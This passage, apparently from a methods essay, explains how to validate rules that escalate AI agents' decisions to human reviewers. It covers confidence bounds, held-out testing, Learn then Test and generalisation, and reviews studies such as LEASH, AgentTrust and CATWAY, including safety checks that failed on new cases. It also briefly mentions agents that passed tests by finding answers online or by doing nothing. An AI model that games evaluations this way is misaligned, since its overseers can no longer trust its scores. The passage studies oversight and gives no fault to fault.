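Suppose the refund company wants 97% of claims to end correctly, and the 1,000 claims in the earlier example are held-out. Reviewers handle 250 of them, and the agent settles 750 and gets 730 right, or 97.3%. The exact lower bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the true success rate at which 730 or more correct settlements would occur only 5% of the time. Here it is 96.1%. The bound on R is then

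0.75 × 0.961 + 0.25 × a_h,

where a_h is the reviewers' success rate. With perfect reviewers, it comes to 0.971 and the rule passes. With a_h = 0.9, it is 0.946 and the rule fails. The lowest a_h that allows a pass is about 99.6%, so a report that said only "passed at 97%" would hide a very demanding assumption about the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues publish this break-even figure for each system they tested, and any team that assumes a value for a_h should do the same.

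### Sixteen systems on 375 held-out audits

The clinical test assumed an a_h of 0.90 and added a margin of 0.05 to the target of 0.76, so a threshold had to reach 0.81 on the development half. The table shows five of the 16 systems.

| System | Cases reviewed | Estimated R | Lower bound | Lowest a_h that allows a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
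| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.890 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.760 |

Fifteen systems passed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a reviewer, so its score is just the assumed a_h. No threshold short of full review reached 0.81 for it on the development half. It produced only five different confidence values across all the cases, and a threshold can't separate cases that have the same value.

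GLM-5.2 failed although its estimate was above the target. Even perfect reviewers would not have prevented this, because they would have seen only 41 of the 375 cases. The cause was mostly luck in the split. With no escalation, GLM-5.2 was right on 75.7% of the development cases but only 71.5% of the held-out ones, so most of its decline had nothing to do with the threshold. Two random halves of this size often differ by about four points.

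The same luck complicates the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, whose accuracies were almost equal only on the development half. On the held-out half, the published results for each type of verdict add up to 282 correct cases for Sonnet 5 (75.2%) and 260 for GPT-5.4 (69.3%). Sonnet 5 could still reach an estimated reliability of 0.80 there with less review, 12.0% of cases against 29.3% for GPT-5.4. But because Sonnet 5 was also about six points more accurate, better routing can't explain all of that difference.

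The review rate also depends on how success is defined. In a second analysis, Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict as a failure if the agent had made a disqualifying mistake in its investigation, which happened in 21.9% of all runs. The average review rate across targets and systems rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 shrank, with rates of 41.6% and 46.9% respectively, and the rates for two Gemini Flash systems rose from about 38% to 100%.

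### What the margin does

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets and 16 systems, producing 496 frozen rules. With the margin, 95% passed, compared with 46% without it. They attribute the difference to selection bias, which they say the margin compensates for.

Selection must play some part, because the search picks the cheapest threshold that meets the reliability target and so favours thresholds that met it by luck. But most of the rules would probably need a margin even without selection. If a rule is fixed in advance and its true reliability is exactly 0.76, its held-out estimate is unbiased, yet a valid 95% lower bound will clear 0.76 at most 5% of the time. In this study the standard error of R is about 2 points for a typical system, so the bound lies about 3.3 points below the estimate. A rule with a true reliability of 0.793 would pass about half the time, and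 one with 0.81 about 80% of the time.

A team could work out the margin from this alone. For a rule to have an 80% chance of passing, its true reliability must exceed the target by about 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors, which is 5 points here. The study used this margin, though for a different stated reason. The inflation from tuning a single cut-off was smaller, at about half a standard error in the depression-screening data, which would be about one point here.

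The two percentages are also hard to interpret as measurements. The 95% includes rules that send every case to review, which pass automatically whenever the target is below 0.90. Systems with few distinct confidence values often overshoot the target because their next available threshold is much stricter, which helps them pass with or without a margin. Neighbouring targets often lead to the same threshold, so the 496 results are far from independent.

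Measuring selection inflation directly would mean comparing the development and held-out estimates for the same frozen threshold and averaging the difference over many random splits. Averaging is necessary because a single split can easily move a system's accuracy by four points, as happened with GLM-5.2.

### What the bound leaves out

If the team drew another 375 cases, the agent's success rate on unreviewed cases and the share of cases sent to review would both change. READY says in its methods section that the bound should allow for both changes, but the calculation in its appendix allows only for the first. It computes an exact bound on the success rate of unreviewed cases, then combines that bound with a_h, treating the observed review share as fixed, as in the refund calculation above.

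The shortcut makes little difference in this study. For GLM-5.2, allowing for variation in the review share would lower the bound by only about 0.02 percentage points. The effect is larger when reviewed and unreviewed cases have very different success rates, because a change in the share then changes R more.

The choice of formula can matter much more. The methods section permits any valid bound for the average of values between 0 and 1. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which places the 95% bound √(ln 20/(2n)) below the estimate, or 6.3 points for 375 cases. GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3, which passed with estimates of 0.796 and 0.809, would fail under this bound. It is looser because it doesn't use the observed spread of the results, and tighter valid bounds exist. Like the evaluation criterion, the formula should be chosen before anyone sees the held-out results.

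The 95% also applies to only one rule at one target. If all 16 systems had a true reliability of exactly 0.76 and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 56%. Chatrath and colleagues say that joint claims about several systems need a procedure designed for them. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by 16. This correction would fail the same two systems as Hoeffding's bound. A company that plans to buy the cheapest passing system is making a joint claim, so it needs such a correction.

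### After a failed test

GLM-5.2 would have passed with a margin of 0.075 instead of 0.05, but 32.0% of cases would have gone to review. Because the 0.075 margin came from the held-out results, the stricter threshold needs to be tested on new cases before the system can be called qualified.

Changing the assumed reviewer accuracy, a_h, can have the same effect as changing the threshold. GPT-5.6-Luna passes if a_h is 80% or 90%, but fails at 85%. At 80%, the development search has to choose a stricter threshold, which sends 56.0% of cases to review, and that rule passes comfortably. At 85% and 90%, it chooses the same looser threshold, which sends 41.6% to review and passes only at 90%. A team that was free to choose a_h after the test could therefore pass this system by choosing 80% or 90%. If a_h comes from measurements of real reviewers, the calculation should also include the uncertainty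 in those measurements.

### Nested cross-validation and LEASH

A 50/50 split uses each label only once, either to choose the rule or to test it. Nested cross-validation uses every label for both purposes by repeating all the tuning inside each round. With 1,000 refund claims in ten groups, the team tunes the rule on 900 claims and scores it on the other 100, once for each group, then combines the scores. If the team has several settings to compare, it runs a second cross-validation within each set of 900.

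Each claim is scored by a rule that was chosen without using that claim. The combined catch rate is calculated from all 100 bad claims, so its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 5.7 for a held-out half with 50 bad claims.

However, the ten rounds may produce ten different thresholds, so the combined score describes the tuning method rather than any single rule. The team will usually deploy an eleventh rule, tuned on all 1,000 claims. A reliable confidence bound on the score is also hard to calculate, because any two rounds share most of their tuning data and their errors are related. Every tuning step must also be automatic, because a developer who improves a prompt by reading failed claims can't forget them before the next round.

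*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to set thresholds for agents that operate a computer. A small model starts each task, and LEASH transfers control to Claude Opus 5 when the small model's internal activations resemble those from its past failures more than those from its past successes. LEASH escalates to a stronger model instead of a person, but the threshold problem is the same.

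The researchers used 99 reference tasks to build the score and set its thresholds. They used ten-fold cross-validation to give each task an out-of-fold score, meaning one from a fit that excluded that task. They set the thresholds on these scores so that half the tasks would escalate, then fitted the final score on all 99 tasks. The evaluation used 262 other tasks.

The paper keeps all the steps of a task in the same group. A preliminary check that didn't do this gave an almost perfect AUROC of 0.997, because steps from one task share most of their context and often their label. The score could reflect which task a step came from instead of signs of failure. With whole tasks kept together, the paper reports AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58 for predicting failure during a task, for the two small models in its comparison. A refund team would make the same mistake if it put some messages from a customer's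 claim in the development set and others in the held-out set.

A threshold chosen to escalate a certain share of cases may escalate a different share of new ones. LEASH aimed for 50%, but the four small models escalated between 43% and 64% of the evaluation tasks. With 99 reference tasks and 262 evaluation tasks, chance would typically shift the rate by about six points, which is enough to explain the results for three of the models but probably not the one at 64%. Wang and colleagues note that the final fit shifts the scale of the scores slightly and that the two sets of tasks may differ. If the refund company aimed to review 25% of claims but the threshold escalated 32%, it would have 70 more reviews per 1,000 claims, so it should test the review rate as well as the catch rate.

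LEASH also shows how evaluation tasks become development tasks. It has one check before the small model starts and another after each action. With later monitoring switched off, it succeeded on about 68% of tasks with both checks and about 72% with only the second. Anyone who drops the first check because of this result will need new tasks to measure how well the simpler version works.

### Guarantees for a threshold chosen on the same data

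Some methods use a single set of labelled cases both to choose a threshold and to guarantee its error rate. They do this by accounting for the search over possible thresholds when making the choice. Two of the best known are Learn then Test and conformal risk control.

Suppose the refund company has a random sample of 100 bad claims and wants its rule to miss no more than 10% of all bad claims. Lowering the threshold saves reviews but can only increase the number of misses. Choosing the lowest threshold that misses no more than 10 of the 100 is slightly too lenient on average, because the search stops at the last point where the sample still looks acceptable.

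Conformal risk control corrects the average. It treats the next bad claim as a possible miss, so with m misses among n bad claims it requires

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10.

For n = 100, this allows nine misses. The method guarantees that the chance of missing the next bad claim is at most 10%, averaged over all the samples the company might have drawn.

Learn then Test gives a guarantee about the threshold actually chosen. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true miss rate is above 10%. The company can start with the strictest threshold and work downwards, stopping at the first one where it can't reject this hypothesis. If the true miss rate is 10%, the chance of four or fewer misses in 100 is 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the company can therefore keep lowering the threshold as long as it misses no more than four claims. It doesn't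 need to correct for the number of thresholds tested, because a threshold that is too low can pass only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

| Method | Misses allowed in 100 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold that looks acceptable | 10 | 10.9% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 9.9% | 45% |
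| Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 4 | 5.0% | 2.4% |

(These figures assume that no two claims have the same confidence. Ties make the thresholds somewhat more cautious.)

A 45% chance of exceeding the limit is probably too high for a company that will choose one threshold and use it for a year, so Learn then Test is the better choice. Conformal risk control makes more sense for someone who sets many thresholds and cares about the average.

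Both guarantees require the labelled claims to come from the same population as future claims. Learn then Test also requires that the cases be independent and that the list of thresholds and the order of testing them be fixed beforehand. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeable cases, meaning that their order carries no information, but its standard form also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Neither method corrects for earlier choices made on the same claims, so the guarantees no longer hold if the company used these 100 bad claims to pick the best of 20 confidence prompts.

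### How many cases are enough?

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a rule escalates all 60 of the test claims that needed a human. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^60, which equals 5% when m is 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 such claims with no misses. If one claim in ten needs a human, a random sample would need about 3,000 claims to include that many.

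When the rule misses some bad claims, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound on its catch rate. The refund rule caught 80 of 100 bad claims, so its exact one-sided lower bound is 72.3%. The next table gives the bound for the same observed rate in tests of other sizes.

| Bad claims in the test | Caught | Lower bound on the catch rate | Claims to label if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 62.5% | 250 |
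| 100 | 80 | 72.3% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76.4% | 4,000 |
| 1,600 | 1,280 | 78.3% | 16,000 |

The distance between the rule's true performance and the pass mark matters at least as much as the size of the test. If the pass mark is a catch rate of 75% and the rule truly catches 80%, the team needs about 440 bad claims for an 80% chance of passing. If the rule truly catches 85%, about 100 are enough. A team with few labels may do better to use a stricter threshold and accept some extra reviews than to test a rule that is barely good enough.

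### Repeated runs are not new cases

An agent may handle the same claim differently each time, so testers often run each task several times. Suppose a team runs 12 claims that need a human five times each, and the rule escalates in all 60 runs. If the team counted these as 60 separate cases, it would put the miss rate below 4.9%. But if the agent treats a given claim the same way every time, the team has learned about only 12 claims, and the upper limit is 22%. To lower that limit, the team would need to test other claims rather than run these 12 again.

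Most agents fall somewhere in between. If each claim has k runs and the correlation between the results of two runs of one claim is ρ, then N runs are worth about

N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 20 claims, five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 100 runs are worth about 24 cases. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how consistent an agent is. With a fixed budget, though, a tester who wants to know the catch rate should usually prefer new claims, unless labelling a claim costs far more than running the agent.

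Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about cases that come from one patient, customer or site. If a single customer filed 30 of the 100 bad claims with the same forged receipt, the rule will probably catch either all 30 or none. A common remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which treats the customer as the sampling unit. It draws customers at random with replacement, includes all of their claims each time they are drawn, and recalculates the catch rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results is an approximate lower bound on the catch rate. This bound is less reliable when there are few customers or one dominates the sample.

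The exact bounds in the clinical study treat all 375 held-out cases as independent. They would be too optimistic if several cases came from the same patient and tended to succeed or fail together.

### Does holding data out waste scarce labels?

Keeping half the labels out of development seems wasteful when each one takes an expert an hour. This objection has some force, and we can calculate where it applies.

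Suppose the team has 100 bad claims and tunes one threshold. If it holds out half of them for testing, the measured catch rate is unbiased but has a standard error of 5.7 points. If it tunes and tests on all 100, the measured catch rate is perhaps 2 points too high, but the standard error is only about 4 points. The typical total error is then √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 points, so reusing the data gives the more accurate figure. If the team chooses among 20 independent rules, reusing the data raises the bias to 7.5 points and the typical total error to about 7.8, so holding out half is better.

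Testing a threshold on the same data used to choose it nearly always makes the rule look better than it is, so a company that approves rules when their scores look high enough will approve too many. Learn then Test avoids this problem for a single threshold without holding out any data, which makes it a good choice when the threshold is the only thing the team needs to tune.

A team can also tune less. The refund threshold of 0.9 came from the costs of errors and reviews, without using any labels. If the team freezes that threshold, it can use every labelled claim for the test. Any miscalibration in the agent's confidence will make the threshold less than ideal, but the test will still measure the rule's performance correctly.

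Testers can also reduce the average number of labels they need by stopping early under a rule fixed in advance. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, the tester compares two hypotheses after each label. Suppose the refund team wants to know whether 2.5% or 5% of the claims its agent settles are wrong. A wrong settlement is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so it adds ln 2 = 0.693 to a running total. A correct settlement subtracts 0.026. The team stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, which keeps the chance of each kind of mistake to about 5%. If the true rate is 2.5%, the test takes roughly 330 labels on average, compared with about 600 for a test of fixed size. These boundaries already allow for repeated looks at the data, whereas stopping as soon as the score looks good does not. The 5% error limits don't apply to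 true rates between 2.5% and 5%, where the test also tends to take longest.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI judge to this test. Its policy, SCALE, decides whether to use the judge, a human, or the judge followed by a human for each item, based on each option's cost and how informative it is likely to be. In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of human-only and AI-only testing. In those that made the permitted error rates stricter, it cost up to 39% less. The savings were largest when both sources were worth using. SCALE behaved almost like a human-only test when human review was cheap and almost like an AI-only test when human review was very expensive.

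SCALE requires information on how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. If this is unknown, Ham and colleagues first have humans and the judge label the same pilot items, which uses up some of the human labels that SCALE would otherwise save.

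## What must be shown before claiming that a rule generalises?

A confidence bound allows for luck in which cases ended up in the test, but not for differences between where those cases came from and where the rule will be used. Suppose the refund team draws 2,000 claims at random from its March records, holds out a random half and scores the frozen rule on that half. The bound then covers that company's claims in March. Extending the bound to April, another company or another agent requires a further test or an assumption.

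### The parts of a claim

A complete claim of generalisation includes the frozen rule, the agent and its version, the target population (the cases, agents and period that the claim covers), the evaluation criterion and the confidence bound. "The rule catches 80% of bad claims" gives only part of the criterion. A reader can't tell whether "bad" means that the agent would have settled the claim wrongly or that the claim broke a written policy, and the earlier examples showed how much the catch rate can differ between the two.

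The frozen rule includes everything that affects its decisions, such as the prompt that asks the agent for its confidence. The agent needs to be specified just as precisely, because different models behave very differently under the same instructions. *DelegationBench* (2026) measured whether ten models acted on a request or asked first. On purchasing decisions, they asked first in 7% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and their agreement with the human annotators' majority ranged from 20% to 90%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ in the accuracy at which they switch from escalating to acting. A rule that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

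An agent's version covers its tools, instructions and computing budget as well as its model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of a limit on how much text an agent may generate, which can stop it before it finishes. The resulting score is wrong as a measure of the agent's general ability. It is right for that agent with that limit, but may not carry over to users who set a higher one.

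### What has to be new in the test

When a set of cases is split at random, both halves have the same authors, customers, season and agent. A rule that relies on something peculiar to that set will therefore do well on both halves. Suppose a fraud ring used forged receipts from one courier in March, and the team's rule escalates every claim involving that courier. The rule will do well on held-out March claims but fail when the ring changes courier.

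To support a wider claim, the test must change whatever the claim says doesn't matter.

| The claim extends to | Test | Sampling unit |
|---|---|---|
| More claims from the same source | Random split | Claim, or customer if some file several |
| Cases from other authors | People who haven't seen the rule write or collect the cases | Author or source |
| New task families or domains | Leave whole families or domains out of development | Task family or domain |
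| Another agent model | Run the frozen rule with models that played no part in development | Model, or model family if its members are similar |
| A later period | Freeze the rule, then score claims filed afterwards | Month or season |
| Real traffic | Label a random sample of live decisions | Company or site, and period |

The rows run roughly from the easiest test to the hardest, but passing one doesn't imply passing those above it. A refund rule might still work during the Christmas season but fail when the company replaces the agent's model.

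The violations that Codex wrote without seeing the detectors showed that changing the authors matters even when the topic stays the same. Time is also easy to overlook. If the team splits a whole year's claims at random, both halves include the weeks after Christmas, so the test can't show how well the rule works in a season that wasn't used to develop it. Developing the rule on claims from January to September and testing it on claims from October to December would show that, though only for one change of season.

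Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, proposed a related scheme for benchmarks. They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the data available to developers. They distinguish four levels:

- A benchmark for one fixed kind of problem, such as US school mathematics, needs unseen samples from the same distribution.
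- A benchmark for one task, such as booking flights, needs samples from a changed distribution, because airlines redesign their websites.
- A benchmark for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs unseen tasks.
- A benchmark for general-purpose agents needs unseen domains.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and gave credit for a suitable held-out set even if the developers only planned to create one. The single benchmark at the first level met the standard, as did three of six at the second, one of eight at the third and neither of the two at the fourth. Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level the developers intended because the benchmark's paper left it unclear.

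Their main example is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, over ten points more than the next best. It used procedures written by hand for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, it opened a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to handle tasks known in advance. But a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard could easily mistake 35.8% for an estimate of how STeP would do on its own site.

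### Five domains are five observations

Suppose the refund company tests its rule on five types of purchase, which it treats as separate domains, with 100 bad claims in each. The 500 bad claims give a fairly precise catch rate for those five domains. But the company has only five examples, one per domain, from which to predict how well the rule will work in untested domains.

If true catch rates vary between domains with a standard deviation of σ_d, and the score within each domain has a standard error of s, the average over D domains has a standard error of

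√(σ_d²/D + s²/D).

Adding claims to each domain reduces s but doesn't change σ_d. Suppose σ_d is 10 points. With five domains and 100 bad claims in each, s is 4 points and the standard error is 4.8 points. With 10,000 bad claims in each, the standard error is still 4.5 points. Spreading the original 500 bad claims over 20 domains, with 25 in each, doubles s to 8 points but reduces the standard error to 2.9 points.

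Here is how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose the catch rates are 88%, 84%, 80%, 76% and 52%, an average of 76%. If the company treats the 500 bad claims as independent draws from one population, the 95% lower bound is about 73%. With the domain as the unit, the bound on the average falls to about 63%. A prediction for one further domain is looser still: the rule could catch as few as 43% of its bad claims. (Both domain-level figures assume that catch rates follow a normal distribution across domains, which nobody can check with five.)

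Scoring each domain as a pass or fail leads to the same conclusion without that assumption. A rule that passes in all five domains tested could still fail in as many as 45% of domains, because a rule with that failure rate would pass all five tests about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To bring that limit down to 10%, the rule would have to pass in 29 domains out of 29. This calculation still assumes that the domains tested are a random sample of those the claim covers, but companies usually test the domains they already have data for.

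Leave-one-domain-out testing makes the most of a small number of domains. The team develops the rule on four domains, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every domain has been left out once. The team should report all five scores, because an average of 76% hides the score of 52% on one domain. In LEASH, Wang and colleagues kept all the steps of a task in one fold, and this method does the same with all the tasks in a domain.

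The conditions and limits of nested cross-validation apply here too. In particular, a domain isn't new if the developers have already read its failures.

### AgentTrust on someone else's cases

Yang's June 2026 follow-up covers a second version of AgentTrust, the set of rules for checking agents' actions. It is one of the few studies to score the same escalation rules on several sets of cases, some further removed than others from the rules' development. The scores differ greatly between sets.

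Yang reused the 300 actions from tuning the rules and the 630 built separately, and added 189 realistic ones after checking them for overlap with the earlier work. A second annotator, who was not an author, relabelled the 189 without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed with a kappa of 0.82. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly.

| | 300 tuning actions | 630 separately built | 189 external |
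|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 94.7% | 95.4% | 48.1% |
| Fixed rules with an added rule pack | not reported | not reported | 56.1% |
| Five language-model judges, each alone | 84.3–89.7% | 76.2–91.0% | 69.8–85.2% |

On the external set, the fixed rules allowed 52.9% of dangerous actions, with or without a warning, compared with 6.1% on the 630 cases. They also interfered with 22.4% of harmless actions, up from 2.1%. With 189 cases in the external set, the standard error of the accuracy is under 4 points, so chance can't explain the 47-point fall in accuracy.

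It is much harder to say what caused the fall, because it combines over-fitting with a change of population. Yang patched the rules after seeing them fail on some of the 630, so the 95.4% is partly a score on development data, and nobody knows what the unpatched rules would have scored. The external set also contains other kinds of threat, many of which depend on an action's purpose rather than on any telltale text.

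Separating the effect of over-fitting from that of the change of population would require a fourth set, made up of new actions of the old kinds, written by other people and scored before any patching. If the rules got 80% of those right, about 15 points of the fall in accuracy would come from over-fitting and the other 32 from the change of population.

Two of Yang's results suggest that the change of population matters a good deal. First, Yang wrote the added rule pack after studying development cases from the external source, then tested it on the held-out ones. The pack recovered only 8 of the 47 points, and it reduced the share of dangerous actions allowed to 33.3% but left interference with harmless ones unchanged. Second, the judges lost about 5 points on average between the 630 and the 189, so the external set is not simply harder for every method. Yang concludes that no set of rules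 could close the gap, because a harmless action and a dangerous one can look identical. That may be right for actions that look identical, but one author's attempt at writing more rules can't show how far a better attempt would get.

The fixed rules beat every judge on the 630 cases but lost to every judge on the 189, so a company that saw only the first test would have chosen the wrong system for the second population. Yang recommends relying mainly on the rules for familiar kinds of action and on a judge elsewhere. Since the results on the 189 cases prompted that advice, the combination must be tested on fresh cases before anyone can claim a score for it. A company following the advice would also need a way to tell which kind of traffic it has.

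Yang notes that all three sets are curated and that real traffic contains a different share of dangerous actions. A single author wrote the rules and ran the evaluation. The external set, however carefully labelled, is only one observation of how the rules perform on a new source.

### A confidence rule moved to new robots

AgentTrust's fixed rules match patterns in an action. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested whether a rule based on a model's confidence generalises better. A language model reads an instruction and a description of a robot's surroundings, and the rule then determines whether to carry out the instruction, ask a question or refuse.

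The model classifies each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and separately rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A fitted formula turns these answers into four probabilities. The rule then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, using a fixed table in which carrying out an unsafe instruction scores 20 and asking about a clear one scores 1. Derner fitted the formula on 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

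| Test set | What is new | Instructions | Mean cost, CATWAY | Mean cost, model told the costs | Mean cost, model simply asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | The instructions | 441 | 0.277 | 0.573 | 0.827 |
| Factory cell and delivery robot | Robots, tasks and safety rules | 181 | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.308 |
| TRUST-NAV | Authors, label definitions and mix of cases | 198 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.402 |

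Costs fell for every method because the new sets were easier, not because the rule improved, so only comparisons within a row are informative. Compared with the two methods in the last columns and an unguarded agent, CATWAY had significantly lower costs in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 on the new robots and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and its costs were never significantly higher.

This is encouraging evidence that a confidence rule can keep an advantage in a new domain. The evidence for this particular design is weaker, because two simpler rules fitted on the same household data did about as well outside the household set. Derner also defined the candidate designs and the procedure for choosing among them after seeing test results, although that procedure used only the calibration data.

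The safety result supports a narrower claim than the headline suggests. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, which puts the true rate for any one set-up below 2.1% at 95% confidence. But 96 of those were household instructions. Only 46 were for the new robots, and for these alone the upper limit is 6.3%. Derner wrote those 46 with the help of a language model, and TRUST-NAV contains no unsafe instructions, so no test set combined new domains, outside authors and unsafe instructions.

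The study has 25 tasks for each of its two new robots, and each task appears in clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe versions. Derner treats the four versions as one unit, so the 200 instructions count as 50 observations. That is the right sample size for a claim about other tasks for these two robots, but for a claim about robots in general there are two observations, or three with TRUST-NAV.

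A simpler version of the rule used only the ten classifications, and with two of the six set-ups it never carried out a clear instruction. These models gave the same answer all ten times in over 90% of cases, so the rule's decisions depended mainly on how reliable it estimated a unanimous vote to be. Under Derner's costs, acting on a unanimous "clear" is worthwhile only if the instruction is at least 89.3% likely to be clear. Calibration on household data put that probability at 88.6% for one set-up and 86.2% for the other, so the rule always asked. On TRUST-NAV, where nearly half the instructions are clear, the average cost of always asking was 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.09 and 0.13 for the full rule. When Derner resampled the household data, the rule always asked with the 88.6% set-up in only about half of the resamples.

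*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of failure in question answering. It calibrated a threshold on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to another. The transferred threshold prevented two of the models from answering any questions. The paper concludes that a team needs some labelled examples from the new domain. A transfer test that reported only errors would miss this failure, so it has to report the review rate as well.

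### When bad claims become rarer

A change in the base rate, the share of cases that are bad, can also make a rule behave differently. The refund rule catches 80% of bad claims and escalates 170 of 900 good ones, or 18.9%. If both rates stay the same while the share of bad claims changes, 1,000 claims with perfect reviewers would give the following results.

| Bad claims | Claims reviewed | Share of reviews that were needed | Cost with the rule | Cost if the agent acts on everything |
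|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 311 | 51% | £2,844 | £8,000 |
| 10% | 250 | 32% | £1,800 | £4,000 |
| 5% | 219 | 18% | £1,278 | £2,000 |
| 1% | 195 | 4% | £860 | £400 |

At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 claims are bad, and the rule catches 8 of them. It also escalates about 187 of the 990 good claims, so only 8 of about 195 reviews are needed. The catch rate is still 80%, but the rule now costs more than having no rule. The two costs are equal when about 2.6% of claims are bad.

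The threshold has become too strict because the agent's confidence is no longer calibrated. There are now 99 good claims for every bad one, up from 9, so the odds that a claim is good are 11 times higher. A claim with a stated confidence of 0.9 had odds of 9 to 1 and now has odds of 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. To act whenever the true probability is at least 0.9, the agent should now act when its stated confidence is about 0.45 or higher.

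That correction is valid only if the remaining bad claims resemble the old ones. If the company lowered the rate by blocking the crudest frauds at submission, the rest will be harder to spot and the catch rate will fall too. The team also has to know the new base rate, which normally requires labelled cases. Derner tried to estimate the new mix of cases from the model's unlabelled answers and adjust the probabilities to match. This raised the mean cost from 0.052 to 0.213 on the new robots and from 0.120 to 0.303 on TRUST-NAV.

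Base rates can also make a transfer result hard to interpret. *HalluScan* (2026) set thresholds in one subject for detecting false statements by language models, then applied them in others. In the scientific questions, 93% of answers contained a false statement, compared with 2.5% in the commonsense ones. Thresholds from subjects with many false answers had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.85 in similar subjects, but 0.06 on commonsense. F1 depends heavily on the base rate, so a detector that flagged every answer, true or false, would score 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. *HalluScan* attributes the pattern mainly to the difference in base rates.

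A tester can avoid this confusion by reporting the catch rate and the share of good cases escalated for each domain. Derner goes further and splits each change in cost into two parts. The first is the change the new mix of instructions would have caused if the rule's cost for each type of instruction had stayed at its household level. The rest comes from the rule doing better or worse on instructions of the same type.

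### What benchmark guidance adds

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned common benchmark failures into a checklist. It covers whether a task requires the ability being tested, whether passing means that the agent succeeded, and what the developers report. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and none met every reporting criterion.

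The checklist for developers includes defining the ability they are measuring, guarding against test answers leaking into training data, estimating how much any known flaw affects the scores, reporting statistical uncertainty, and comparing results with suitable baselines. Even a trivial baseline can be informative. In the airline part of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of tasks were deliberately impossible, and the correct response was to leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and scored higher overall than an agent built on GPT-4o. The equivalent baselines for an escalation rule are escalating every case, escalating none, and escalating as many cases as the rule does, but choosing them at random.

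Zhu and colleagues also show that a test can go out of date even when the agent hasn't changed. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which made one agent's score 28 points too low. A refund team that reuses last year's test claims after the returns policy has changed will get a similar error, because some of the labels will be wrong.

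Kirgis and colleagues add that scores alone can't support three inferences: from the score to the agent's ability, from that ability to usefulness in practice, and from there to safe deployment. They recommend checking each inference by reading logs of what the agent saw and did. Agents have passed tests by finding the answers online, for example, and customer-service agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Pass/fail scoring treats an error that large the same as an error of a few pence.

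Reading the logs would help a refund team judge whether its rule is likely to transfer. If the rule escalated most bad claims because of the courier that the fraud ring used in March, the team might notice this in the logs and would then know that the catch rate depends on something temporary. The team would still need to test the rule on later claims, because reading logs finds only the problems that someone recognises.

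### Two claims about the refund rule

Suppose the team has scored its rule on the 1,000 held-out claims from March, and the rule caught 80 of the 100 that the agent would have settled wrongly. The test supports this claim:

"The rule escalates at least 72% of the claims that the agent would settle wrongly (95% confidence; we observed 80 of 100). This applies to claims that our company received in March, with the threshold frozen at 0.9 and the agent version we used that month. The rule sent 25% of all the March claims to review. An investigator who could not see the rule's output decided which settlements were wrong."

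The statement specifies the rule, agent, population, criterion and bound. Because the records were drawn at random from March, the result can be applied to the rest of that month, provided that no single customer filed a large share of the bad claims.

This claim overreaches:

"The rule catches at least 72% of the mistakes that AI agents make on refund claims, and about a third of its escalations are necessary."

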